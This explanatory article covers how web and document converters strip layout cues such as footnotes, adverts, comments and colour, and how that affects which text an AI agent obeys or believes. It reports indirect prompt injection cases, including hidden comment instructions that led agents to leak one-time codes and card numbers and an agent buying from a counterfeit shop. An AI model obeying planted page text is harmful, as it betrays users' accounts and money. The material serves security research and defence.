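# How Page Layout and Formatting Affect Which Text an AI Agent Trusts

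## What page layout tells readers, and what reaches an AI agent

Page layout is the arrangement and styling of text, such as headings, columns, type sizes, boxes and footnote marks. People use it to find their way around a page and to judge how much each piece of text counts. An AI agent is a language model that reads outside material and takes actions for a user, such as browsing or filling in forms. It usually works from a converted copy of the page, which loses some of the layout. Security researchers worry about this loss because strangers can write on many web pages, and some now write text aimed at agents. An agent can also make mistakes on a page where nobody intends harm.

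In an invented example, a camping website reviews a portable water filter. Under a heading with the filter's name, a staff reviewer reports that it removes 99% of bacteria. A small raised number after the figure leads to a footnote at the bottom of the page, where the site adds that the figure came from the manufacturer and that its own laboratory could not reproduce it. A box in the right-hand column advertises a rival filter. Below the article, a hiker comments that stream water needs no filtering above the tree line. In grey type at the very end, the site discloses that it earns a commission on sales and does not give medical advice.

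A person sorts all this in a few seconds. The heading gives the topic, and the main text is what the site vouches for. The raised number links the footnote to one sentence, so the reader knows exactly which claim it narrows. A competitor paid for the box. The comment comes from a stranger, who may be right but whom the site does not vouch for, and the disclaimer limits what the site takes responsibility for. Little of this depends on the wording. If the hiker's sentence were moved into the article unchanged, people would read it as the reviewer's advice. A layout cue is any feature of position, structure or appearance that tells a reader what a piece of text is or how much it counts.

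American advertising policy relies on the same habit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, treats an advert that passes for independent content as deceptive. The FTC (2015) explains in its guidance that people who know something is an advert will probably weigh its claims differently, and may decide not to read it. In its formal policy statement, the FTC (2016) applied this reasoning to the source of a message, which typically affects how much credibility consumers give it.

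Some of these cues also exist in the page's code. HTML, the markup language of the web, has an "aside" element for material separate from the main content. WHATWG's *Sections*, a chapter of the standard that the browser makers maintain, lists sidebars, pull quotes and advertising among its uses. A site can mark up reader comments as articles nested inside the main article, each with a footer for the commenter's name and the time. Under the standard, author information on the main article does not apply to the articles nested inside it. The "small" element marks disclaimers and caveats. According to *The small element*, from W3C, the web's older standards body, it does not lower the importance of text that the author has marked as important.

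This markup leaves out information even before anyone converts it. An aside can hold a paid advert or a quotation from the article itself, so the tag separates the text from the rest of the page without showing whether it is an advert. Sites also don't have to use these elements. A designer can build the whole page from generic boxes and rely on readers to tell the parts apart by how they look.

### How the page reaches the model

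Suppose a user asks an agent to check whether the filter is good enough for a week in the mountains and to order one if it is. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, describes the basic mechanics. The model writes a message addressed to a tool, in this case a browser. A program outside the model fetches the page, and the browser builds the DOM, its internal tree of the page's elements. A converter then produces a page view, the form in which the page reaches the model. This may be plain text, Markdown (text with light marks for headings and lists), HTML, a screenshot, or the accessibility tree, a reduced version of the DOM, made for screen readers, that lists each element's role and label. The application adds the result to the conversation as a new message and runs the model again. This cycle repeats until the model ends its turn.

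For each run, software breaks the conversation into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or fragments of an image. The model takes them in as one sequence that contains the user's request, the review, the rival's advert and the hiker's comment.

Converters have good reason to discard much of a page. In *Building Browser Agents*, an account of running a commercial agent for a year, Vardanyan (2025) describes a single text box in an online form that takes up more than 100 lines of HTML but only two entries in the accessibility tree. Most of what disappears here is decoration. But Vardanyan also reports that agents struggle with visual hierarchy, which people grasp at a glance, and that structured text views omit cues such as the distance between elements. Vardanyan distinguishes these observations from production from laboratory benchmarks.

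Flattening is conversion that keeps the words of a page but drops the cues that set its parts apart. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, attributes it to the reuse of formats made for other purposes. Screenshots exist for people, the DOM for scripts and the accessibility tree for assistive software, and none was designed to show an agent whose words it is reading. After conversion, an outside company's advert and the shop's own checkout button are, in Iqbal's phrase, "both just text".

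Iqbal focuses on provenance, the record of which party created or changed a piece of content. Outside parties appear on 92% of web pages, by a count Iqbal cites, and the median site among the thousand most popular includes 66 of them. When an outside company's script writes text into a page, the browser records the site as the source of that text. Across 1,270 real pages, the browser misattributed 58.7% of third-party elements this way. Some of the provenance information an agent would need is therefore missing before any converter runs.

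### The authority to instruct

Authority to instruct is the standing that makes an agent obey a text as a command. The user who asked for the order has it, but nobody writing on the filter page does, including the hiker in the comments. Applications record this difference with role tags, which label text in the model's input as coming from the system, the user, the model itself or a tool. OpenAI adds a separate tag for the developer who built the application.

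OpenAI ranks these tags by authority. The company's fixed rules come first, followed by system messages, developers, users and a set of default guidelines. Tool messages rank below all of these, at a level named "No Authority", along with quoted text and file attachments in any other message. A fetched web page arrives as a tool message, so any instruction on it counts only as information about the page. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, still describes this chain of command as the core of the Model Spec. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a similar rule. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, classes tool results, documents and search results as "conversational inputs". The model should take note of instructions in these inputs but not follow them directly. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, their presence is a fact about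 the email and may bear on what the user wants done.

The rule has an exception when users give a text some of their own authority, and layout matters in these cases. Someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature normally wants it to respect the project's README file, and OpenAI expects the model to do so, though it holds that a random web page deserves no trust. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the agent to follow the security steps on an internal wiki page, but an intruder has altered some of the IT department's text. OpenAI wants the agent to stop and ask when it reaches steps that weaken security. The whole page has a single role tag, so the tag cannot help the agent tell which lines the intruder wrote.

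Tags may also be unable to enforce the distinctions they mark. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases. A programmer can use a parameterised query to guarantee that a database engine will never run a visitor's text as a command, but a model has no such separate channel. David C writes that there is only ever the "next token", and that schemes that label some text as data add a distinction the underlying technology lacks. On this view, the low rank of tool messages is a trained tendency, stronger in some models than in others, and David C thinks nobody may ever close the gap completely.

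When the tendency fails, the agent obeys the comment. On the filter page, a comment might ask AI assistants to do something the user never wanted, such as sending the order to a different shop. Iqbal cites real incidents in which hidden instructions in Reddit posts and comments led deployed agents to leak users' one-time login codes and credit card numbers. Working inside the users' logged-in accounts gave the agents access to codes that the commenters could not have reached alone. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges.

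### The authority to inform

Authority to inform is what makes an agent believe one text over a competing one. The filter page misleads the agent in this way even without an attacker. The agent reads that the filter removes 99% of bacteria, repeats the figure to the user and places the order. It repeated the figure accurately, but the page also had a footnote retracting it. The converter may have dropped the footnote, or left it forty paragraphs below the claim with no mark to connect the two. Or the model may have received the footnote intact and given it no weight.

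In a published test, researchers asked Comet, Perplexity's agentic browser, to buy a watch from a counterfeit Walmart site. Iqbal reports that in some runs Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase within seconds, without asking for confirmation. Since it had been told to buy the watch, its mistake was believing that the site was Walmart's.

The guidance for models is less detailed about what to believe than about what to obey. Askell and colleagues want Claude to trust a well-established programming tool more than a low-quality website, and OpenAI likewise asks the model to weigh how trustworthy a tool's output is. This advice mostly grades whole sources, so it gives little help with a page where the article, the advert and the comment came from the same address in the same fetch. For commands, an agent can apply a blanket rule without any layout, which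 is that nothing on a page should direct it unless the user has delegated authority to that page. No such rule works for belief, because an agent that discounted everything it read would be useless, and one that believed everything equally would trust the hiker as much as the laboratory. The agent has to distinguish between parts of the same page, and flattening removes the cues that mark those differences.

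Comments, adverts and hidden strings have low authority, so an agent should not follow instructions in them or trust them over the main content. But the agent should trust the footnote on the filter page over the claim the footnote qualifies, even though the footnote is small, pale and far from that claim. An agent that gave less weight to small type at the bottom of a page would wrongly favour the claim.

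The two kinds of authority also overlap in practice. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model screening blog comments for spam reads an advertisement containing a line, addressed to language models, that says the comment is relevant. The line is worded as a claim but is meant to dictate the model's verdict, and the correct answer is still "spam".

### Indirect prompt injection

The broader term, prompt injection, dates from 2022. It covers applications that join a developer's instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt and rely on a boundary between them that the model does not enforce. At first, researchers mostly pictured the attacker as the user, trying to hijack a chatbot or extract its hidden instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user places instructions in outside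 content so that a model reading it will follow them. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's system and only has to leave the text where the model is likely to retrieve it, such as on a website, in an email or in a code repository.

Greshake and colleagues showed that this worked on products of the day, including code-completion tools and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. Bing Chat's sidebar in the Edge browser could read whatever page the user had open, and instructions on that page affected the model even when the user could not see them. The researchers compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's code. They also observed that a model compromised by an injected command may misinform the user by misreporting a source or leaving one out.

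Those systems are long out of date, but the problem persists. Iqbal quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Researchers usually score such attacks by their attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent followed the injected instructions. The rate depends on the stage at which they count successes. Iqbal planted attacks in 1,091 real web pages and counted those that got through the agent's planning stage, which was 73.1% with a conventional planner.

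### From a lost cue to a changed decision

Lost layout can change what an agent trusts only if conversion removes a cue and that removal alters the agent's behaviour.

A model may identify text correctly even after conversion removes its formatting. If a comment loses the box around it but opens with its author's name and a date, those words remain in the plain text, and a capable model may recognise the comment from its tone alone. The model can also make mistakes when the formatting survives. For example, the converter may pass along the markup for an aside intact, and the model may still treat the advert inside it as part of the article.

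Comparing the original page with the converter's output shows what conversion removes. Testing whether the removal matters requires keeping the words the same, changing only the cue, and comparing what the agent does. Much of the security research was designed for other purposes. Iqbal's defence cut the share of attacks that got through planning from 73.1% to 12.8%, but it shows the model one element at a time and restricts what each element can trigger, as well as recording who wrote it, so the drop reflects the whole design. A successful attack on a flattened page is even weaker evidence that the lost formatting matters, because the agent might have obeyed the same comment with its box, author's name and date intact.

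## How web pages are converted to text, and which cues survive

A converter can keep the footnote on the filter page and mark it as a footnote, for example by preserving the link from the raised number. It can flatten the footnote, keeping the words without the mark, so that it becomes another sentence near the end of a long text. Or it can delete the footnote. A model may still recognise a flattened commission disclosure from its wording. But if the converter deletes the disclosure along with the menus, no model can recover it or tell from the input that it is missing. Deletion can also protect the agent by removing adverts it might otherwise believe.

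Which cues survive depends mostly on how the page is converted to text. Developers choose a conversion method based on its cost and what the agent has to do on the page, and even products from the same company can differ. The independent tester rhyannonjoy found that the web fetch tool in Anthropic's API passes page text directly to Claude, whereas Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has another model summarise the page first.

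### Stripping the tags

The simplest converter parses the HTML into a tree, collects the text between the tags and throws the tags away. The get_text function in Beautiful Soup, a Python library, works this way. Even this method depends on a decision about what counts as text. Richardson (2021), the library's maintainer, explains that from version 4.9.0 get_text returned nothing for scripts, style rules and templates, because their contents are not text in the document as a whole.

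Trafilatura, another Python library, has a similar function that outputs all the text in a document, including navigation and footers. Trafilatura's *Python usage* manual recommends it only as a last resort because it ignores the context of each passage. Its advantage is that the footnote, the rival's advert and the hiker's comment all reach the model, but they arrive unmarked.

Headings lose less than footnotes or adverts when a page is converted to text. In *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, Freeburg (2026) measured how well five language models, none of them yet tuned for conversation, predicted the prose that follows a heading. Deleting the heading made the prose harder to predict, but keeping the title and removing only its usual mark made no measurable difference. In Freeburg's example, a chapter title in *Moby-Dick* on a line of its own still marks the start of a new chapter without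 the Markdown sign in front of it. The experiment measured prediction, not trust, but it suggests that a heading keeps some of its function when its formatting is stripped. A footnote or an advert is harder to recognize without its formatting, because it usually consists of full sentences and looks like any other paragraph.

### Extracting the main content

Much of the text on a web page is boilerplate unrelated to the article, such as menus, cookie banners and sidebars. Extractors try to delete it and return the rest, which saves tokens and reduces noise in the model's input.

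Readability, the extractor Mozilla maintains for Firefox, guesses what an element holds largely from its class name. Designers add these names for styling, but they often hint at the element's content. According to the documentation of zerodep, which reimplements the algorithm, Readability first removes scripts and style rules, then removes elements with names like "sidebar", "comment" or "footer", and turns some generic boxes into paragraphs. *WCXB* (Foley, 2026), a benchmark for extractors, reports that Readability also scores page elements by text density.

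The lists of names are public, and small changes to them affect which text a model receives. The version on Searchfox, Mozilla's code browser, treats "sponsor", "related" and "gdpr" as signs of unlikely content. A second list, which includes "article", "main" and "content", keeps elements that the first list would otherwise remove. A reader's comment in a box named "comment-content" matches both lists, so it is kept at this first stage. An older copy in the Chromium code repository has "foot" on the first list, which also matches "footnote", and it counts "footnote" against an element again when scoring. The Searchfox version has "footer" instead, which does not match "footnote". The choice between "foot" and "footer" can therefore determine whether an agent sees a footnote saying that a laboratory failed to reproduce a figure.

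According to the Chromium copy of its instructions, Readability returns the article both as HTML and as text with every tag removed. A developer who uses the text version loses both the parts of the page that Readability deleted and the formatting of what remains.

Trafilatura first applies rules that exclude elements such as navigation bars, as NVIDIA describes in the documentation for its own data tools, and concentrates on the article body. If the result is too short, it falls back on Readability and on jusText, an extractor that classifies blocks of text. By default, Trafilatura returns plain text that includes comments and tables but omits link targets and formatting. The hiker's comment, which Readability would probably delete, therefore appears below the review. The default output does not label it as a comment, although another function in the library returns comments in a separate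 field. Freeburg found that Trafilatura always marks lists but marks headings only when the developer asks for formatting.

One extractor may find no text on a page where another finds some. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of tools that site owners use against AI crawlers, Trafilatura found no main text in 1,999 of 2,000 decoy pages made up of a title, metadata and links, while two other extractors kept the text of the links. *PACE* (2026) reports that Trafilatura recovered none of the tables on one financial site, scoring 0.000, while an extractor adapted to that publisher scored 0.919. Program code can also be lost or damaged. In the examples shown in *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026), jusText removed code blocks entirely, and Trafilatura kept them but collapsed their spacing, which matters in a language like Python because indentation determines what a program does.

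### Markdown and filtered HTML

Markdown keeps more structure and adds little length. A converter such as html2text replaces tags with short symbols: number signs for headings, asterisks for bullets and bold type, brackets for links. It does not try to find the main content, and basic Markdown has no symbols for adverts, sidebars, reader comments or page footers, so these look like normal paragraphs in the output. Developers often run an extractor first and convert only what it keeps.

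Some systems use a language model to convert pages. Jina AI's ReaderLM-v2, for example, converts HTML to Markdown. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) warn in *Dripper* that such models can repeat themselves or produce text that was never on the page. Rule-based converters don't invent text, though they can drop parts of the page, such as a caveat.

Liu and colleagues also measured what the formats cost. Raw HTML averaged 44,590 tokens per page on their benchmark, and the main content as Markdown averaged about 2,345. In a separate sample of 14,000 pages, 21% exceeded 128,000 tokens. Long inputs are disproportionately expensive, because a model compares every token with the others. For a model with *L* layers of width *d*, Liu and colleagues estimate that reading *N* tokens takes roughly

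24*Ld*²*N* + 4*LdN*²

arithmetic operations. The second term grows with the square of the page's length and overtakes the first once *N* exceeds 6*d*. In the small model they used, that happens at about 6,100 tokens, so a typical raw page lies far beyond the crossover.

Filtered HTML keeps the tags that carry structure and drops the rest. In Liu and colleagues' system, this cut the average page to 6,960 tokens. Their filter deletes scripts, style rules, page headers and "aside" elements, then removes every attribute except class names and identifiers. They keep those two because such names often show what a block is for. A box named "sponsor" keeps its name if the designer built it from a generic element, but the filter deletes the whole box if the designer used the "aside" tag, as the HTML standard recommends. The filter also removes link targets, so a raised footnote number no longer links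 to its note. It removes the attributes that hide elements too, so any hidden text that remains looks like visible text.

In Liu and colleagues' system, a small model labels each block of this filtered page as main content or other. The program then assembles the final text from the blocks labelled as main. To produce training examples, they had a larger model label about a million pages and instructed it to mark a block as "other" whenever the right label was unclear. The system is therefore more likely to drop a hard-to-classify caveat than to keep it.

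### The accessibility tree and the screenshot

Besides the text, an agent that has to press buttons needs to know which elements it can use and how to refer to them. Playwright, Microsoft's browser automation tool, supplies both in a snapshot of the accessibility tree. Each line gives an element's role, its name and sometimes a state or level. Playwright takes these from the HTML or from ARIA, a set of labels that developers can add for assistive software. In the example to-do list in Playwright's *Snapshots*, the title is a level-one heading, the tasks are list items and the footer has the role "contentinfo". Every element has a short reference that the agent can use in a click command. A newer command-line version saves the snapshot to a file and returns a link to it, according to Playwright, so the model sees the page only if it opens the file.

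This route marks more kinds of text than Markdown does, provided the site's developers marked up the page properly. Vardanyan found unlabelled buttons even in well-known form builders. Some sites show help text beside a field on screen but put it at the end of the page's code, with no reference to the field it explains. A caveat placed that way would reach the model in full but separated from the claim it qualifies.

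The accessibility tree can also omit visible text or include text that isn't visible on the page. The aria-hidden attribute removes text from the tree but leaves it on the screen, as the Accessibility Developer Guide's *Hiding elements from screen readers using aria-hidden* explains. Text that a developer has moved off the edge of the screen stays in the tree. Developers often do this for good reasons, such as giving blind users an instruction that sighted users can infer from the layout.

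A screenshot is the only common view that preserves colour, type size and position. It also leaves out text that the browser never draws. For applications such as Google Sheets, which draw their contents on a canvas, the tree contains little useful information and a screenshot may be the only useful view. However, a screenshot normally covers one screenful, so the agent can't see a footnote further down until it scrolls there. Vardanyan reports that models misjudge the position of small, crowded targets such as the days in a calendar, and recommends combining the tree with occasional screenshots.

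Images of tables can take fewer tokens than text. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) compressed pictures of tables to 64 tokens each. With two of the models tested, this produced answers about as accurate as those from Markdown, or better, while using 8% to 35% fewer tokens overall. These were tables in documents, though, and a whole web page with pale small print is harder to compress.

### Text hidden by styling

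A browser draws a page from the HTML, which holds the words, and the style rules, which determine how the words look and whether they appear. Most extractors read only the HTML, so their output includes white text on a white background and paragraphs that the style rules hide, and doesn't distinguish either from visible text.

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) tested this with an imitation council page about bin collections that contained six notes addressed to AI assistants. One was in an HTML comment, which is a remark in the code that browsers do not display, and another was in an image's alternative text. The other four were in a block hidden by styling, in white text on a white background, in an element one pixel in size, and in plain view. These four reached the agents as ordinary page text, indistinguishable from the collection days. The comment and the alternative text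 did not reach them because extractors collect text nodes, and neither is one. The agents followed none of the notes.

The test covered one page and one person's home system, so the count of four doesn't generalize, but the explanation does because it follows from how extractors work. Some extractors do look for hidden text. A recent one, decruft, removes elements whose own code makes them invisible or fully transparent. A visibility check in the Firefox code on Searchfox looks for a "hidden" attribute, aria-hidden, or a style on the element itself that hides it. Checks like these miss text hidden by rules in a separate style file. To catch white text on a white background, a converter has to work out the colour of both the text and whatever is behind it, which means doing much of the browser's work. A check that relies on aria-hidden can also delete visible text.

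HTML comments don't always get removed either. Coding agents often read Markdown files and discussions from GitHub in raw form, with comments intact. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub and found hidden text in 3.4% of them, nearly all of it in HTML comments. That figure includes all hidden text, most of which may not be aimed at agents.

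### One page through four routes

The following page is invented. It is a shorter version of the filter review, with a dagger as its footnote mark. One harmless sentence about a tent is invisible in a browser. The outputs come from applying each route's rules by hand, not from running the tools.

```html
<nav><a href="/filters">Filters</a></nav>
<article>
  <h1>Brook filter</h1>
  <p>It removes 99% of bacteria.<a href="#note">†</a></p>
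  <p style="display:none">The reviewer owns a green tent.</p>
  <p class="footnote" id="note">† Maker's figure. Our laboratory
     could not reproduce it.</p>
</article>
<aside class="sponsor">Try the Rill filter instead.</aside>
<section class="comments">
  <p>Nobody needs a filter above the tree line.</p>
</section>
<footer><small>We earn a commission on sales.</small></footer>
```

Stripping the tags keeps every sentence:

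```
Filters
Brook filter
It removes 99% of bacteria.†
The reviewer owns a green tent.
† Maker's figure. Our laboratory could not reproduce it.
Try the Rill filter instead.
Nobody needs a filter above the tree line.
We earn a commission on sales.
```

A careful reader can still use the two daggers to match the footnote to its claim. But nothing shows that the Rill sentence is an advert or that a stranger wrote the sentence after it, and the tent now reads as part of the review.

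An extractor that makes a single pass with the older Readability name list and a visibility check returns much less:

```
Brook filter
It removes 99% of bacteria.†
```

The conversion removes the advert, the comment and the hidden sentence, which helps the user. It also removes the commission disclosure and the footnote, so the remaining text is clean and short but misleading. The dagger that marked the footnote is still there.

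A Markdown converter that keeps links within the page produces this:

```
[Filters](/filters)

# Brook filter

It removes 99% of bacteria.[†](#note)

The reviewer owns a green tent.

† Maker's figure. Our laboratory could not reproduce it.

Try the Rill filter instead.

Nobody needs a filter above the tree line.

We earn a commission on sales.
```

The heading and the footnote link now have marks. The last three lines are no clearer than before. In the accessibility tree, slightly simplified, the page looks like this:

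```
- navigation:
  - link "Filters"
- article:
  - heading "Brook filter" [level=1]
  - paragraph:
    - text: It removes 99% of bacteria.
    - link "†"
  - paragraph: † Maker's figure. Our laboratory could not
    reproduce it.
- complementary: Try the Rill filter instead.
- paragraph: Nobody needs a filter above the tree line.
- contentinfo: We earn a commission on sales.
```

The tent is missing because the browser has applied the styling. The advert is marked only by the role "complementary", which is used for asides, because its class name, "sponsor", does not enter the accessibility tree. The comment's only label was also a class name, so it is lost too, but the comment still appears outside the article.

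### Which cues survive which route

In the table, "marked" means the words arrive with some sign of what they are, and "unmarked" means they arrive without one. Colour has no words of its own, so each conversion route either keeps it or loses it. The main-content column assumes plain-text output, the Markdown column assumes that nobody removed boilerplate first, and the filtered-HTML column follows Liu and colleagues' rules.

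| Cue | Tags stripped | Main content | Markdown | Filtered HTML | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings | Unmarked | Unmarked | Marked | Marked | Marked, with level | Marked |
| Footnote links | Unmarked | Unmarked, or note deleted | Marked if the converter keeps in-page links | Unmarked; target deleted | Marked as a link | Number visible, target not |
| Sidebars | Unmarked | Usually deleted | Unmarked | Deleted if tagged as an aside | Marked if tagged as an aside | Marked |
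| Navigation | Unmarked | Usually deleted | Unmarked, but recognisable as links | Marked if the tag or class name shows it | Marked if tagged | Marked |
| Disclaimers | Unmarked | Deleted in footers, unmarked in articles | Unmarked | Marked if the tag or class name shows it | Only the surrounding footer is marked | Marked by size and place |
| Adverts | Unmarked | Usually deleted | Unmarked | Marked if the class name shows it | Unmarked unless labelled in words | Marked if the design sets them apart |
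| Colour | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Hidden text | Unmarked | Unmarked, or deleted by a visibility check | Unmarked | Unmarked | Depends on how it is hidden | Absent |

Most of these entries are based on documented rules, not counts. Nobody appears to have measured how often footnote links, disclaimers or colour survive the conversion of web pages. The closest evidence on footnotes is for Word files: *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) found that two extractors drop them. The evidence on hidden text comes from Saxton's single page. For screenshots, "marked" means only that the cue is in the image, and a model may still overlook it.

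### What extraction benchmarks score

Most extraction benchmarks count words, so they don't fill these gaps. Foley ran 13 extractors on 1,497 pages of seven types. For each page, people and language models had prepared an unformatted reference text containing the main content. The F1 score combines the share of extracted words that belong to the reference with the share of reference words that the extractor found, and it ignores word order. An extractor could attach the laboratory's footnote to a different claim, or merge every heading into the paragraph below it, without lowering its score.

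By this measure, the six leading systems handle articles well, scoring between 0.87 and 0.93. On forums they scored between 0.52 and 0.79, partly because some treat anything named "comment" as boilerplate. This rule protects an agent from a stranger's remark under a review, but on a forum it can discard the posts that make up the page.

Foley also checked for specific phrases, which comes closer to measuring deletion. Resiliparse, a fast extractor popular for building training data, let through 22.8% of the boilerplate phrases it should have removed. Goose3 let through only 2.4%, but it missed half of the phrases it should have kept. Neither number measures what happened to disclaimers. The benchmark counts footers as boilerplate, so it scores deleting a commission disclosure from a footer as correct. Adverts are also hard to study here because Foley removed advertising tags from the pages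 before the test.

WebMainBench, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues built from 7,809 pages, is somewhat stricter. It converts each result to Markdown and compares runs of five tokens, so a misplaced sentence can lower the score, and possibly a missing heading mark can too. Its reference texts include readers' comments but leave out usernames and times, so an extractor must return comments without the commenters' names to get a perfect score. That may be sensible for training a language model, which is what Liu and colleagues had in mind, but an agent needs the names to decide whom to believe.

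A few tests do score how well structure survives conversion. *AICC* (2025) checks whether code, formulas and tables come through intact, and its measure for tables compares the arrangement of cells as well as their contents. The extractor it presents scored above 0.90 on code and formulas and 0.74 on tables. These are the structures that matter for training on technical material. There is no comparable test for cues to authority, such as the link between a claim and its footnote.

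### Whether HTML is already good enough

Publishing pages in a format made for agents would be one way to avoid the losses from conversion. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) argues that HTML exists to render content for human perception and that the web needs a format designed for agents. It proposes the Agent Text Markup Language, which would describe the meaning of content directly. Publishers would also attach machine-readable statements of where the content came from and how closely a human supervised it. Iqbal makes a related complaint, that current page views do not show whose words an agent is reading, but addresses it inside the browser instead of replacing the format.

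The opposing view is that HTML already contains most of what agents need and that converters discard it. Tan, Dou and colleagues claim in the title of a 2025 retrieval paper, cited in *LatentMD* (2026), that HTML is better than plain text for representing retrieved knowledge. Liu and colleagues' results offer some support. When they gave filtered HTML to three large commercial models of 2025 and asked which blocks were main content, the resulting texts scored about 0.90 to 0.91, against 0.64 for Trafilatura on the same pages. Evidently, the tags, class names and wording still held enough information for a capable model to separate an article from its surroundings. Agents can also complete many tasks on the web as it stands. Vardanyan's agent, which relies on accessibility trees with some images, completed about 85% of 53 browser challenges, compared with 95.7% for people.

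Preserving more structure does not always improve accuracy. HTML can represent several levels of table headers exactly, while Markdown flattens them. Yet *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* compared the two formats and found that Markdown gave similar accuracy with 8% to 17% fewer tokens.

HTML has no element for a paid advert or a footnote, which is a better argument for a new format than site owners' inconsistent use of HTML's meaningful tags. Liu and colleagues also note this inconsistency, but it is a poor argument for a new format because the same site owners would have to adopt it. HTML looks adequate for finding the main text and pressing the right button, but it does much less to show who is speaking and who paid for the content.

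A new format could add the missing labels, but publishers would have to apply them honestly, and a site that disguises its adverts from people has little reason to label them for machines. Bandara and colleagues also want separate versions for people and agents to coexist during a long transition. A site owner could then tell an agent something that its user would never see, without hiding any text.

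## What conversion loses in ordinary office documents

Someone who styles text on a web page may want to mislead the reader, but someone writing a document for colleagues usually wants to be understood. The author of a safety policy in Word might color one requirement red or highlight it in yellow to show that it matters more than those around it. In *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) tested whether a language model can still identify the emphasized requirements after a converter has processed the file. Nobody had planted text in the documents, so the model's mistakes were not the result of an attack.

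The three Amazon researchers scanned 6,462 Word files from a public collection of policies and procedures. They found red text or a visible highlight in 32.8% of the files. In 10.3% of all the files, this formatting was on a sentence stating an obligation, where losing it is most likely to matter.

The researchers asked a model to list every requirement that the document's author had "singled out for special attention or elevated priority". Word records the colour and highlighting of all text, so the researchers could take the right answers from the file. A requirement counted as marked if it was red or highlighted, and the unmarked requirements in the same document served as decoys. The researchers kept only documents with at least one marked and three unmarked requirements, and rejected those in which only the marked sentences used urgent words. This left 84 documents, with 332 marked requirements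 and 4,192 unmarked ones.

A program, not a language model, scored the answers. It counted a requirement as found if four consecutive content words from the requirement's opening appeared in the answer. In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 read several versions of 76 of the documents. The team's own parser adds tags for colour and highlighting. An existing tool, docx2python, keeps character formatting as HTML. Docling, a popular converter, produces Markdown, and the version with the least formatting was plain text.

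### Wrong guesses and omissions

Four measures describe the results. Precision is the share of the listed requirements that the author had really marked. Recall is the share of the marked requirements that made it onto the list. F1, which Foley also used to score web extractors, is low whenever either precision *P* or recall *R* is low:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The false-positive rate is the share of unmarked requirements that the model wrongly listed. There were more than 12 unmarked requirements for every marked one, so even a small false-positive rate means many wrong items on the list.

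F1 was 0.690 with the team's parser, 0.150 with Docling and 0.075 with plain text. Docling looks like the better of the two poor performers, but F1 hides how differently they failed. Zhao and colleagues report precision for each version but not recall, which follows from rearranging the formula:

*R* = F1 × *P* / (2*P* − F1)

For Docling, whose precision was 0.196, this gives a recall of 0.150 × 0.196 / (0.392 − 0.150), or about 0.12. Dividing recall by precision gives the length of the model's list relative to the number of marked requirements. The last two columns of the table show this per 100 marked requirements.

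| Version | F1 | Precision | Recall (derived) | False-positive rate | Items listed | Items right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team's own parser | 0.690 | 0.824 | 0.59 | 0.011 | 72 | 59 |
| docx2python | 0.586 | 0.797 | 0.46 | 0.010 | 58 | 46 |
| Docling | 0.150 | 0.196 | 0.12 | 0.043 | 62 | 12 |
| Plain text | 0.075 | 0.437 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 9 | 4 |

With Docling's output, the model listed 62 items, nearly as many as when it could see the colours, but about 50 of them were wrong. With plain text it listed almost nothing, and its false-positive rate was less than half the rate with the colour tags in place. Zhao and colleagues write that losing formatting makes agents "confidently wrong" rather than visibly incomplete. That fits the Docling result, but the plain-text errors were mostly omissions. Both failures are hard to notice, because the converters reported no error and a short list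 doesn't show what is missing.

The paper does not explain why Docling's output drew so many more guesses. Markdown keeps heading and bold formatting, which plain text drops, and a model looking for signs of special attention may have picked text formatted that way instead.

The wording of the requirements did little to show which ones were marked. The researchers trained a simple word-based classifier to separate marked from unmarked requirements, and it scored 0.664 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Searching for urgent words scored 0.508. The researchers call 0.664 a ceiling for any method that ignores formatting, but that is too strong, because a language model may pick up things that a word-based classifier cannot. Only 7% of the requirements were marked, yet 44% of the few items the model listed from plain text were correct.

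With plain text, none of the six models tested, five from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, had an F1 score above 0.075. With the colour tags in place, scores ranged from 0.164 for the newer Claude Sonnet 5 to 0.687 for Claude Opus 4.6. Zhao and colleagues report a recall of 0.09 and a precision of 0.96 for Sonnet 5, and present these as another effect of the missing cue. But those figures give an F1 of about 0.16, which matches its score with the cues present rather than its plain-text score of 0.018. Sonnet 5 could do the task, since it passed a control test in which the document named the flagged requirements in words. Even with the colour tags, it left out nine in ten of the marked requirements, so a model may not use a cue even when conversion preserves it.

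### Which cues carried the effect

To find out which kinds of formatting mattered, the researchers removed one kind at a time from their parser's output, leaving every word in place. Average F1 per document fell by 0.302 without the highlight tags and by 0.262 without the colour tags. Removing bold, italic, monospace or strikethrough changed it by no more than 0.003. Removing colour cut the score on colour-marked documents from 0.699 to 0.214 but hardly affected highlighted documents.

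Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that bold is too common to be informative. One document contained more than a thousand bold markers. Bolding every heading and defined term doesn't single anything out, whereas people use colour and highlighting sparingly.

This is plausible, but the test can't confirm it, because the answer key counted only red or highlighted requirements as marked. It treated requirements in bold black type as decoys, however important their author thought them, so bold had little chance to help. The strikethrough result is even less informative, because the question was about priorities, and a crossed-out deadline is one that no longer applies. An agent that lost the strikethrough could still act on the wrong date. The test does show that the model relied on colour and highlighting when it had them, and couldn't recover the same information from the wording when it didn't.

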